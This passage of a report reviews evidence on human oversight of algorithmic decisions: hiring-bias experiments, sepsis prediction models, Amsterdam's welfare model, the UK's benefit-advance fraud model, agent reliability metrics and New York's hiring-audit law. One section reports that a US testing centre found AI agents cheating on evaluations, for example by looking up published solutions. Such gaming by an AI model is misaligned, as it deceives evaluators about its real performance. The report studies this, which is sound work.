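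*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports Wilson's conclusion that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless they were obvious. Results from participants who called the recommendations unimportant partly support this. Their choices moved by about 4% on average when an extreme bias matched common racial stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against them.

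The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so no single recommendation was clearly wrong, and a hurried reviewer could reasonably use the AI to break a tie. Automation bias therefore doesn't explain all of the result. The problem was the pattern across candidates, and each participant saw the extreme version of it in only one set of five résumés. A caseworker who reviews one file at a time would have similar trouble noticing that a score treats two groups differently, because detecting the difference requires counting decisions by group.

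### Two studies in working institutions

Admissions officers at a selective US university were harder to sway. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on 19,545 real applications. The researchers built two models of similar overall accuracy that scored each applicant from 1 to 10, based on the university's past decisions. Officers saw only one of the two scores, picked at random.

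The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants, by an average of two points. This let the researchers test whether applicants benefited when, by luck, the higher score was shown. About 4.4% of applicants shown with the higher score were admitted, compared with 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. The estimated effect was 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.1. The effect could easily be zero, but it could also be 1.1 percentage points, which would raise a typical applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

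The experiment cannot show whether the officers paid little attention to the scores or relied on them but ignored small differences. It also cannot show that the officers corrected errors, because there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit. But the results make it unlikely that the officers simply copied the scores, as many of Wilson and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

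Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could check the list or skip it and search for themselves. The data cover 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

The measure was an impact ratio, the selection rate for women with searchable CVs divided by the rate for men. Contacting the AI's top candidates automatically would have given a ratio of 0.70. The ratio was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the list and 0.85 over the whole task for those who checked it. Among those who checked it, the ratio was 0.79 for candidates they contacted from the list and 0.88 for candidates they found afterwards by searching.

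The study did not randomise which lists recruiters checked. Recruiters decided this partly by the difficulty and industry of the job, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect the kinds of vacancy involved. A better comparison uses only the vacancies where recruiters checked the list. There, the ratio rose from 0.71 for the AI's top candidates to 0.79 for those the recruiters contacted from the list. Human review therefore seems to have reduced the gender gap, even though the recruiters could not see candidates' names, photos or recorded gender.

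The ratio compares all searchable women with all searchable men, whatever their qualifications, so it is an imprecise measure of discrimination. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower it even if every recruiter were fair. But occupational differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the ratio was only 0.59 among CVs that Jobindex had classified under electrician.

### Why monitors missed the largest errors

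*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people improve predictions that they are allowed to adjust. Its 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, estimated how 20 US high school students had scored in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and the other could adjust it.

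Adjustment made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentile points in the group that could adjust and 17.4 in the group that could not. Participants adjusted 60% of the worst quarter of recommendations, which missed the true result by at least 26 points, and 64% of the others. When they did adjust, the average change was 9.6 points for the worst recommendations and 11.3 for the rest.

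This result is less surprising given that the participants had the same nine facts as the model. If a student shows few signs of academic ambition but does brilliantly in maths, the model will predict too low a score, and the person reviewing the prediction probably will too. Nothing on the screen shows that the recommendation is wrong, and the prediction may look especially sensible. In the benefits office, a caseworker can correct the mistake about the insurance payout only if the insurance letter is in the file.

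The experiment also comes close to the comparison needed to test the claim about oversight, because the human and machine recommendations for each student were almost identical. Participants adjusted both equally often, but when they did, they moved the machine's number by about 0.9 points less, a sign of automation bias. Their final predictions were off by 18.3 points after machine advice and 17.7 after human advice, a difference small enough to be chance. They also corrected the largest errors less, whether a human or the machine had made them. Much of the failure, at least in this experiment, was therefore a weakness of review in general.

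Allowing adjustments also raised the share of choices in favour of the model over a human adviser from 66% to about 73%, and raised participants' confidence in their predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100. Their predictions were slightly worse, so the rise in confidence gives some support to Green's warning about false security.

### Following the machine or following a prejudice

A reviewer can also make a system's decisions worse by overruling it. Suppose the benefits office's score flags two honest claimants, one of them born abroad, because of similar insurance payouts. A caseworker with automation bias defers to the score and suspends both payments, although the letters explain the money. A prejudiced caseworker reads the same letters but overrules the score only for the claimant born locally, and suspends the other's payments.

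Gaudeul and colleagues found more evidence of the second kind of failure. The professionals' stated preferences for men or women, and for Germans or Italians, affected their choices as strongly with AI advice as without it. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine, rather than automation bias. The advice still had some influence, so a biased model and a biased reviewer could both affect the same decision.

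Judges have overruled algorithms in a similarly uneven way. Lee and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Alex Albright of a Kentucky bail reform that recommended a default decision based on a risk score. Judges were more likely to override the default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In Virginia, by contrast, judges who received risk scores for sentencing were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. That may have been a defensible judgment about youth, which the score counted only as a source of risk.

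An office that counts only how often staff overrule the score cannot tell whether caseworkers defer to it too much or overrule it out of prejudice. It needs to know whether the overruled scores were wrong and whom the changes helped. The two problems also need different remedies. Hiding the score until the caseworker has recorded an opinion may reduce automation bias, but it gives a prejudiced caseworker more freedom.

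### When reviewers do correct errors

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, cited by Lee and colleagues, examined a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

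A 2022 study of the same county by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that staff also reduced a racial disparity. The gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation would have been 20% with the algorithm alone, but was 9% after staff review. The smaller gap is evidence that reviewers do not always copy or amplify a machine's bias, though it does not prove that their individual decisions were right.

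Changes to the review process have had mixed results:

- **Order of advice.** Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked participants to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice did more damage when participants saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterwards.
- **Bias training.** Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing candidates. Their choices went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between specific conditions was.
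- **Noticing bias.** Wilson and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment with 260 participants, by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed that these were biased.
- **Explanations and practice.** An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it.

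The studies differ in who the reviewers were and what they could learn about a case.

| Study | Reviewers | Form of advice | Relevant information the system lacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Hiring and banking professionals | Grades with explanations | None |
| Wilson and colleagues | People recruited online | Recommended candidates | None |
| Sele and Chugunova | Mostly students | A number already filled in | None |
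| Lee and colleagues | Admissions officers | A rough score for setting priorities | Recommendation letters and school reports |
| Kaya and Bogers | Professional recruiters | A list of 100 candidates | Candidates found by their own searches |
| Allegheny County studies | Trained hotline staff | A risk score | What the caller had said |

Reviewers did better, or at least copied the system less, when they had information it lacked. Experience alone did not seem to be enough, since Gaudeul and colleagues' participants were professionals too. The extra information could plausibly explain the difference, but this is untested because the studies also differ in task, country and measure of success. A good test would keep the reviewers and cases the same and vary only whether the file contained the extra information.

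*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a framework with four conditions for effective oversight. A reviewer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (which fatigue can weaken) and the motivation to do the job properly. In the paper's own workshops, participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check each one and found this ineffective and frustrating. Reviewers with so little time can't work out which decisions need changing, even if they have the formal power to change all of them.

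### Whether an ethics code changes what developers choose

Professional codes of ethics are meant to encourage people who build systems to prevent errors before a reviewer sees them. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work. Telling some participants to consider the code had no observable effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

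The result is evidence against the idea that a written principle changes decisions by itself, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If half of the 168 participants saw the code and a question had two equally popular answers, the groups would have had to differ by about 22 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference on that question. Combining the 11 problems makes the test more sensitive, but it could still miss the effect of a code that helped with only one or two of them. There does not seem to be a published direct replication.

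The experiment also tested only a weak use of a code. Participants answered questions about imaginary situations, where most people may already know the respectable answer. A real developer might know that a fraud score needs a field for hospital stays and still leave it out to meet a deadline. A code could help if the developer could cite it to a manager, or if someone could lose their job for ignoring it, but a questionnaire doesn't reproduce either condition.

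The warning about discrimination in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment failed in a similar way. In both experiments, people received relevant ethical information, but they had no specific requirement to meet and nobody checked the result. This supports the claim that principles need something more to affect decisions, although neither experiment tested whether evidence about a system's behaviour would be enough.

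### From short tasks to daily casework

Short experiments are good at isolating causes because researchers can plant an error, randomly choose who sees it, and know the correct answer at once. A real benefits office would need eight months to find out whether a caseworker was right to suspend a payment. If people cannot detect an error when they have the relevant facts and are paid for accuracy, lawmakers should not assume that they will detect it at work.

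The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over. Wilson and colleagues' participants made four choices in a session of about 25 minutes, and Gaudeul and colleagues' participants made 12. A caseworker may review 40 files a day for years. Boredom and fatigue could make the caseworker less careful than a participant, but experience and advice from colleagues could improve the decisions. The caseworker may also worry more than a participant would about leaving a family without rent money, since the family is real, or about being blamed for missing a fraudster.

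*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not see whether their feedback had any effect. A filter for choosing which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and being able to share examples gave them a sense of community. Neither feature removed their doubt about whether their work mattered, because the assistant's behaviour did not change in response to each correction. Eight tutors are too few to show how common this doubt is, but a half-hour experiment would probably have missed it.

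An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, argued that the law should require randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems. The benefits office could run one during its normal work. For a random half of the flagged files, caseworkers would record their own decision before learning that the score had flagged the claimant. The office would mix in some unflagged files so that caseworkers couldn't guess which were flagged. It could then compare how often caseworkers suspended honest claimants in each half.

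With 1,000 honest claimants in each half, the office could estimate the difference to within about 4 percentage points. It would also have to investigate the claimants whom caseworkers cleared, because otherwise a lenient caseworker who missed a lot of fraud would look like an excellent reviewer.

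## Field measurements: how deployed systems behave against what was claimed

A randomised trial in the benefits office would need the office's cooperation. Outsiders more often have to measure a system as they find it, mainly in three ways. In an external validation, they apply a model to new cases, usually somewhere other than where it was built, and compare its predictions with what happened. They can also compare error rates between groups. For systems that may answer the same question differently each time, such as agents built on language models, they repeat the same task several times.

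### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported that the sepsis model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation covering 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a typical alert threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

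*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model scored between 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and 0.83 in validations at other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models also performed worse and less consistently in outside validations than in the company's own figures.

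Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) was the first external validation of this version at several health systems, and covered 227,091 hospital visits. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity).

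| Health system | AUROC | Score that triggers an alert | Patients flagged who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old model had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic's own tests of the new version had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. This time the company's claim was roughly accurate, although performance varied more between hospitals than its figures suggested.

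Because sepsis is uncommon, a model can have a high AUROC even when most of its alerts are false. Of every 10,000 visits in the Michigan analysis, about 410 involved sepsis, and the model caught 246 of those. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly did not flag, was 83%, so it also flagged about 1,630 patients who did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but sepsis was rarer there than in Oregon, so a smaller share of its flags were correct.

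The ground truth is also imperfect. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so their figures left out untreated sepsis. An alert could also prompt a doctor to place those orders, and the alert would then be counted as correct. Overall sepsis rates did not change when the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small.

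The researchers could do this because they worked at hospitals that held both the scores and the patient records. Even so, a major validation took about three years to appear after each release, although a smaller one of the second version came out in 2025. That gap is long, but there is no sign from two releases that it is widening. Despite its poor results, the first version was still in use at more than 100 healthcare organisations in August 2025, when 731 hospitals were using the new one.

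### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to measure fairness before its system affected anyone. Smart Check was a model that screened welfare applications for those that deserved an investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, no bias against vulnerable groups and better results than its caseworkers. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and gave it 15 features, excluding gender, nationality and ethnic background.

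Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tested the model. Several measures of fairness were available, and they disagreed about the first version:

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
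| False discovery rate | What share of the flags are wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | What share of people who need no investigation does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |

A Dutch applicant could complain that flags on Dutch people were wrong more often, although Dutch applicants did better on the other three measures. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

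It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-investigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The caseworkers' own selections had different biases. Caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men and, apparently, non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

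To correct the model, the city gave more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants who had warranted an investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the remaining cases. On the test data, Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same false positive share. However, the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and so did the gap in the false discovery rate.

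From June to August 2023 the corrected model screened all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations went up, and the share that found a problem was almost the same as for caseworkers. The city shelved Smart Check that November.

One likely reason for the extra investigations is that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were marked as worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, so suspicious applications were far more common in the training data than in practice. A higher threshold could have corrected for this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and three months of applications may be too few to rule out chance for every group. The pilot also had no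 current human baseline, because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening.

This is the clearest case here of a measurement changing a decision. Before the pilot, the City of Amsterdam had said in its public algorithm register that it would decide afterwards whether the new method was better for residents. It therefore had a point where it could stop, and little depended on the system yet. The city had also heard strong criticism from a council of welfare recipients, according to Lighthouse Reports, but went ahead with the pilot.

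### The UK's fraud model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to decide which requests its staff should check for fraud. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* dates the model's use from May 2022.

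Reviewing staff do not see a risk score or learn that the model made the referral, and DWP mixes in requests that the model rated low-risk. This design should limit automation bias.

*Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, contains DWP's latest detailed fairness figures. Each figure is a relative likelihood, which is one group's rate divided by a comparison group's rate. DWP calls a difference notable if the ratio is below 0.8 or above 1.25, an extension of the four-fifths rule. A referral counts as correct if the member of staff refused the advance.

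| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

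The ratio for people aged 66 and over was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

These ratios also reveal something that the assessment does not calculate. Let t be the share of referrals of UK nationals that are correct. The share of non-UK nationals' requests that the model wrongly refers, divided by the same share for UK nationals, is

2.27 × (1 − 0.97t)/(1 − t)

This ratio is at least 2.27 for any value of t, and it is also the ratio of the two groups' false positive shares, the measure Amsterdam chose. The disparity is worse than the gap of about 30% between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants that Amsterdam tried to correct. By the false discovery rate, however, the British model treats the two nationalities almost equally.

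DWP looks for consistency between the two columns, so it rated the result for couples as good because both ratios are below 1. But if 40% of referrals of single people were correct, only about 10% of referrals of couples would be. A couple whose advance is delayed by a check could reasonably dispute that rating.

The department concluded that there was minimal concern of discrimination. It decided to keep using the model but retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. A wrong referral usually does little harm. Advances that staff approved after a referral typically arrived one day later than those that nobody checked, though a day can matter to someone with no money for food.

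DWP also reports that fraud is 2.9 times as common among the requests the model flags as in a random sample. It describes that sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that DWP sampled the same fraction of each group, because the ratio could not exceed 2 if the sample were half high-risk and half low-risk.

The model's effect on total fraud is much less certain. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's top official to MPs, put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. DWP estimated all fraud on advances at between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 and between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap, and the department also introduced other controls. It has no formal programme of random checks that would show exactly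 how many requests are fraudulent.

DWP had the data all along, but outsiders waited more than three years for it to disclose detailed fairness results. In 2024 UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that DWP was running a fairness analysis every week. Public Law Project, a legal charity, complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that DWP had mentioned one analysis in its annual report without publishing the results. The charity later obtained an 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

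IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that DWP was testing another model, which picks existing Universal Credit claims for review.

### Agents that answer differently each time

An agent built on a language model may give identical cases different results, which a fraud score normally doesn't. A claimant would care about this inconsistency, but an average success rate doesn't measure it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates average success from consistent success. If testers run each task n times, Pass^1 is the average share of runs that succeed, and Pass^n is the share of tasks on which every run succeeds.

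Suppose two agents each process ten benefit applications five times. The first always gets the same eight right and the other two wrong. The second gets every application right four times out of five. They are equally accurate, with a Pass^1 of 80%, but not equally reliable. Pass^5, the share of applications an agent gets right all five times, is 80% for the first and zero for the second. The second agent's errors are arbitrary, so a claimant might fix one by applying again. The first agent will reject the same two people every time, which is worse for them but makes the fault easier to find.

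*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides consistency further, into whether an agent reaches the same result, takes similar steps, and uses similar amounts of time and money. The steps matter to an auditor because a procedure that changes with each case is hard to check. The paper tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. These results date from February, and the leading models have changed since.

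For banks and insurers, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes publishing such measures separately, along with how often an agent breaks rules or attempts prohibited actions. Testers would set minimum acceptable results before the runs. With a single combined score, an agent could offset rule-breaking with speed and low cost.

Cheating makes average success still harder to interpret. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, searched its own past evaluations and found agents that had used their tools to cheat. In one form of cheating, an agent finds information the test's designers never meant it to have, such as a published solution. Staff confirmed every case CAISI counted, but NIST, the standards agency that CAISI is part of, warns that the search tool may have missed others.

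A cheating rate averaged over many tests has the same weakness as Pass^1. Across 20 tests with the same number of runs each, a rate of 10% could come from an agent that always cheats in two tests or from one that cheats occasionally in all of them. The rate also doesn't show how often an agent would cut corners in casework. Still, an agency that pays for an agent by the number of cases it closes would want to know whether it tends to look for shortcuts.

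Anyone with access to a public model can run tests like these without asking its developer for data, so the tests can be done soon after a release. It is not yet clear whether the results change what developers release or what agencies buy.

### Comparisons with human decisions

A system's error rate is hard to judge without knowing how often people would have been wrong doing the same job. In the hypothetical benefits office, four out of five flags are wrong. If nine out of ten of the old tips and hunches were wrong, using the score spares many honest claimants an investigation. If only six out of ten were wrong, the office should probably go back to tips.

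The field cases make only part of this comparison. DWP compares its model with a random sample rather than with the in-person checks its staff used to make of claimants' circumstances before paying an advance. The sepsis study comes closer. In the cases the new version caught, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the hospital, before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. These times exclude the 40% of cases that the model missed and a doctor presumably caught.

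Several stronger comparisons favour the algorithm. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied New York judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers used the fact that similar cases went to judges of differing leniency, more or less by chance. This let them start with the defendants whom lenient judges released, have an algorithm pick the riskiest of them to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate, and compare the resulting crime with that judge's record. They estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without more crime. However, these estimates come from simulations, and real judges can ignore an algorithm's advice.

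Medical trials have measured what happens when people do use the system. In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 80,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for the usual reading by two radiologists. The share of false alarms was the same, and AI support cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. At MetroHealth, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to usual care with or without an automated sepsis warning for staff. Patients in the warning group typically got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

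Aman Boussina and colleagues (2024) found a 17% relative fall in sepsis deaths after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a different model. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time, though the researchers adjusted for earlier trends.

These results count against any general claim that delegation makes decisions worse. They also show why the accuracy of alerts is not enough to judge whether a system helps. A warning that is usually wrong may be worthwhile if checking it takes a minute and missing sepsis can kill. But the medical systems all left the decision to trained staff who could examine the patient, and the patient's true condition usually became clear soon. A benefits office that suspends a payment on the basis of a file and waits eight months for an answer has neither advantage. Amsterdam compared its model with caseworkers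 in such a setting and found hardly any improvement.

### Which systems outsiders can measure

Nobody chose these systems at random. Each became measurable because somebody outside the developer or agency had a way to get at it.

| System | Time in use before the main published results | Who had the data | What changed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epic sepsis model | About three years for each version | Hospitals that used it | Epic rebuilt the first version, but many customers kept it |
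| Smart Check | None before the three-month live pilot | The city | Amsterdam shelved it |
| UK advances model | About three years | DWP | DWP decided to retrain it |
| General-purpose agents | Varies, since testing can start on release | Anyone who runs the tests | Not yet clear |

Outsiders may find it easier to study careful organisations. Amsterdam handed over its documents and code promptly, while Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. If more careful organisations are also more open, the published results make systems look better than they are on average. But journalists and campaigners look hardest where they expect to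 find a scandal, which has the opposite effect, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

Even a cooperative owner controls much of what outsiders can check. European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. In Britain, DWP published a transparency record for the advances model in December 2025 but withheld the model's architecture, training data and frequency of use.

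The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, saw confidential DWP material on a site visit. Its report, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), says this and DWP's other evidence satisfied the IMA that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA closed the matter in August with no further action. Its finding is narrower than DWP's own figures because it covers only whether the model uses nationality. Smart Check did not use nationality either, but its first version still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often.

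Even a system's owner can lack data on some groups. DWP analyses a characteristic from its voluntary equality questionnaire only if at least 70% of claimants have answered, and too few of the claimants flagged by the model had. DWP could therefore test only one characteristic protected by British equality law, which was age. The published tables cannot show whether the model treats people differently by race, sex or disability.

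Private systems are the largest gap in this evidence. None of these cases involves a credit score or a CV filter, although New York City requires some employers to publish bias audits of hiring tools. A regulator could reduce the selection problem by picking systems at random from a public register and requiring their owners to run a standard set of tests, but it would still miss unregistered systems.

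## Studies of audits and governance tools: whether the controls work

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required some employers to commission independent audits of their hiring software and publish a summary of the results. The law is one of the few controls on private decision systems that outsiders have examined in detail. Researchers have collected the published audits, and the New York State Comptroller has checked how well the city enforces the law. They found that few employers publish anything, and that an audit can meet every legal requirement and still miss discrimination.

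### What an audit can examine

In a companion to Mökander and Axente's paper, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) define ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether the past or present behaviour of software, or of the organisation that uses it, is consistent with relevant principles or norms. Mökander's work distinguishes three types of audit by what the auditor examines.

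| Type | What the auditor examines | What it could find in the hypothetical benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality audit | The rationale behind decisions | The score treats any irregular income as a sign of fraud |
| Code audit | The source code | A programmer typed an income limit with a digit missing |
| Impact audit | The effects of the system's outputs | Honest claimants born abroad are more likely to be wrongly flagged |

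An auditor who did only one of these could easily miss the office's main problem, because the code may work exactly as intended and an impact audit reveals a disparity without explaining it.

An auditor's access limits which types of audit are possible. An auditor with "black-box" access can submit cases and see the results, which is enough to measure some effects but seldom enough to find their cause. Inspecting the model or testing its parts separately requires more access, which vendors often deny to protect their trade secrets. One compromise is to let auditors run any test through a remote connection without seeing the model's parameters.

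Independence matters because the organisation under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to pick the data set that makes the results look best. It is hard to get both independence and access, because the vendor's own engineers have the most access but are the least free to publish, and journalists who are free to publish may never see the data.

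### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains that the law bars employers from using a covered tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice to candidates must explain how to request a different selection process, although the employer need not offer one.

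The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not have a job with or a financial interest in the employer or vendor. Under the rule, the employer or vendor can still choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

This is a narrow impact audit. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. Neither calculation requires ground truth, such as how well the new employees later perform. But the audit cannot show whether the tool picks good candidates, or whether it wrongly rejects more good candidates from one group than from another. Those measures can conflict with equal selection rates when the share of good candidates differs between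 groups.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the rule, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If an employer gives a CV score 40% of the weight, and experience and education 30% each, the law covers the tool that produces the score. If the employer changes the weights to 40% each for the score and experience and 20% for education, the law probably doesn't cover it, because the score no longer outweighs every other criterion.

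In practice the employer makes this judgment, and no outsider sees the weights. Many employers have no formal weights. Even if its recruiters followed a tool as closely as the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment did, an employer could plausibly say that the recruiters made the decisions, and publish no audit.

Local Law 144 also sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the rule's own examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women and 0.58 for white applicants as a whole. An employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might be breaking other discrimination laws. The law also doesn't require anyone to decide whether to keep the tool, a decision Amsterdam made after its pilot.

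A law that banned every tool with a ratio below 0.8 would ban some of them by chance, because some ratios come from small samples. The figure of 0.33 compares 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median, with 16 Hispanic men, 12 of whom did. If two more of the women had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 0.56. Such a law would also give auditors and vendors more reason to search for flattering data. Lawmakers could instead require an employer to investigate a low ratio and publish an explanation.

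### Why a missing audit proves little

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for audits early in the law's first year. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to comply, so these figures are not compliance rates in the usual sense. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 of these employers, but 9% if it covered 200. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit cannot be treated as a violation. An employer without a report may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit and then decided that publishing it was too risky.

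That last possibility is realistic because a low published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Fines under Local Law 144 are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation could cost at most $547,500 a year, while a large discrimination case could cost far more. An employer might find it cheaper to break the audit law than to publish an audit with bad results, especially if it does not expect the city to notice.

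Published audits probably show better results than the average tool would. The reports found for the 2024 study contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8. Employers with worse results could have withheld them, fixed their tools, or decided that the law did not apply to them.

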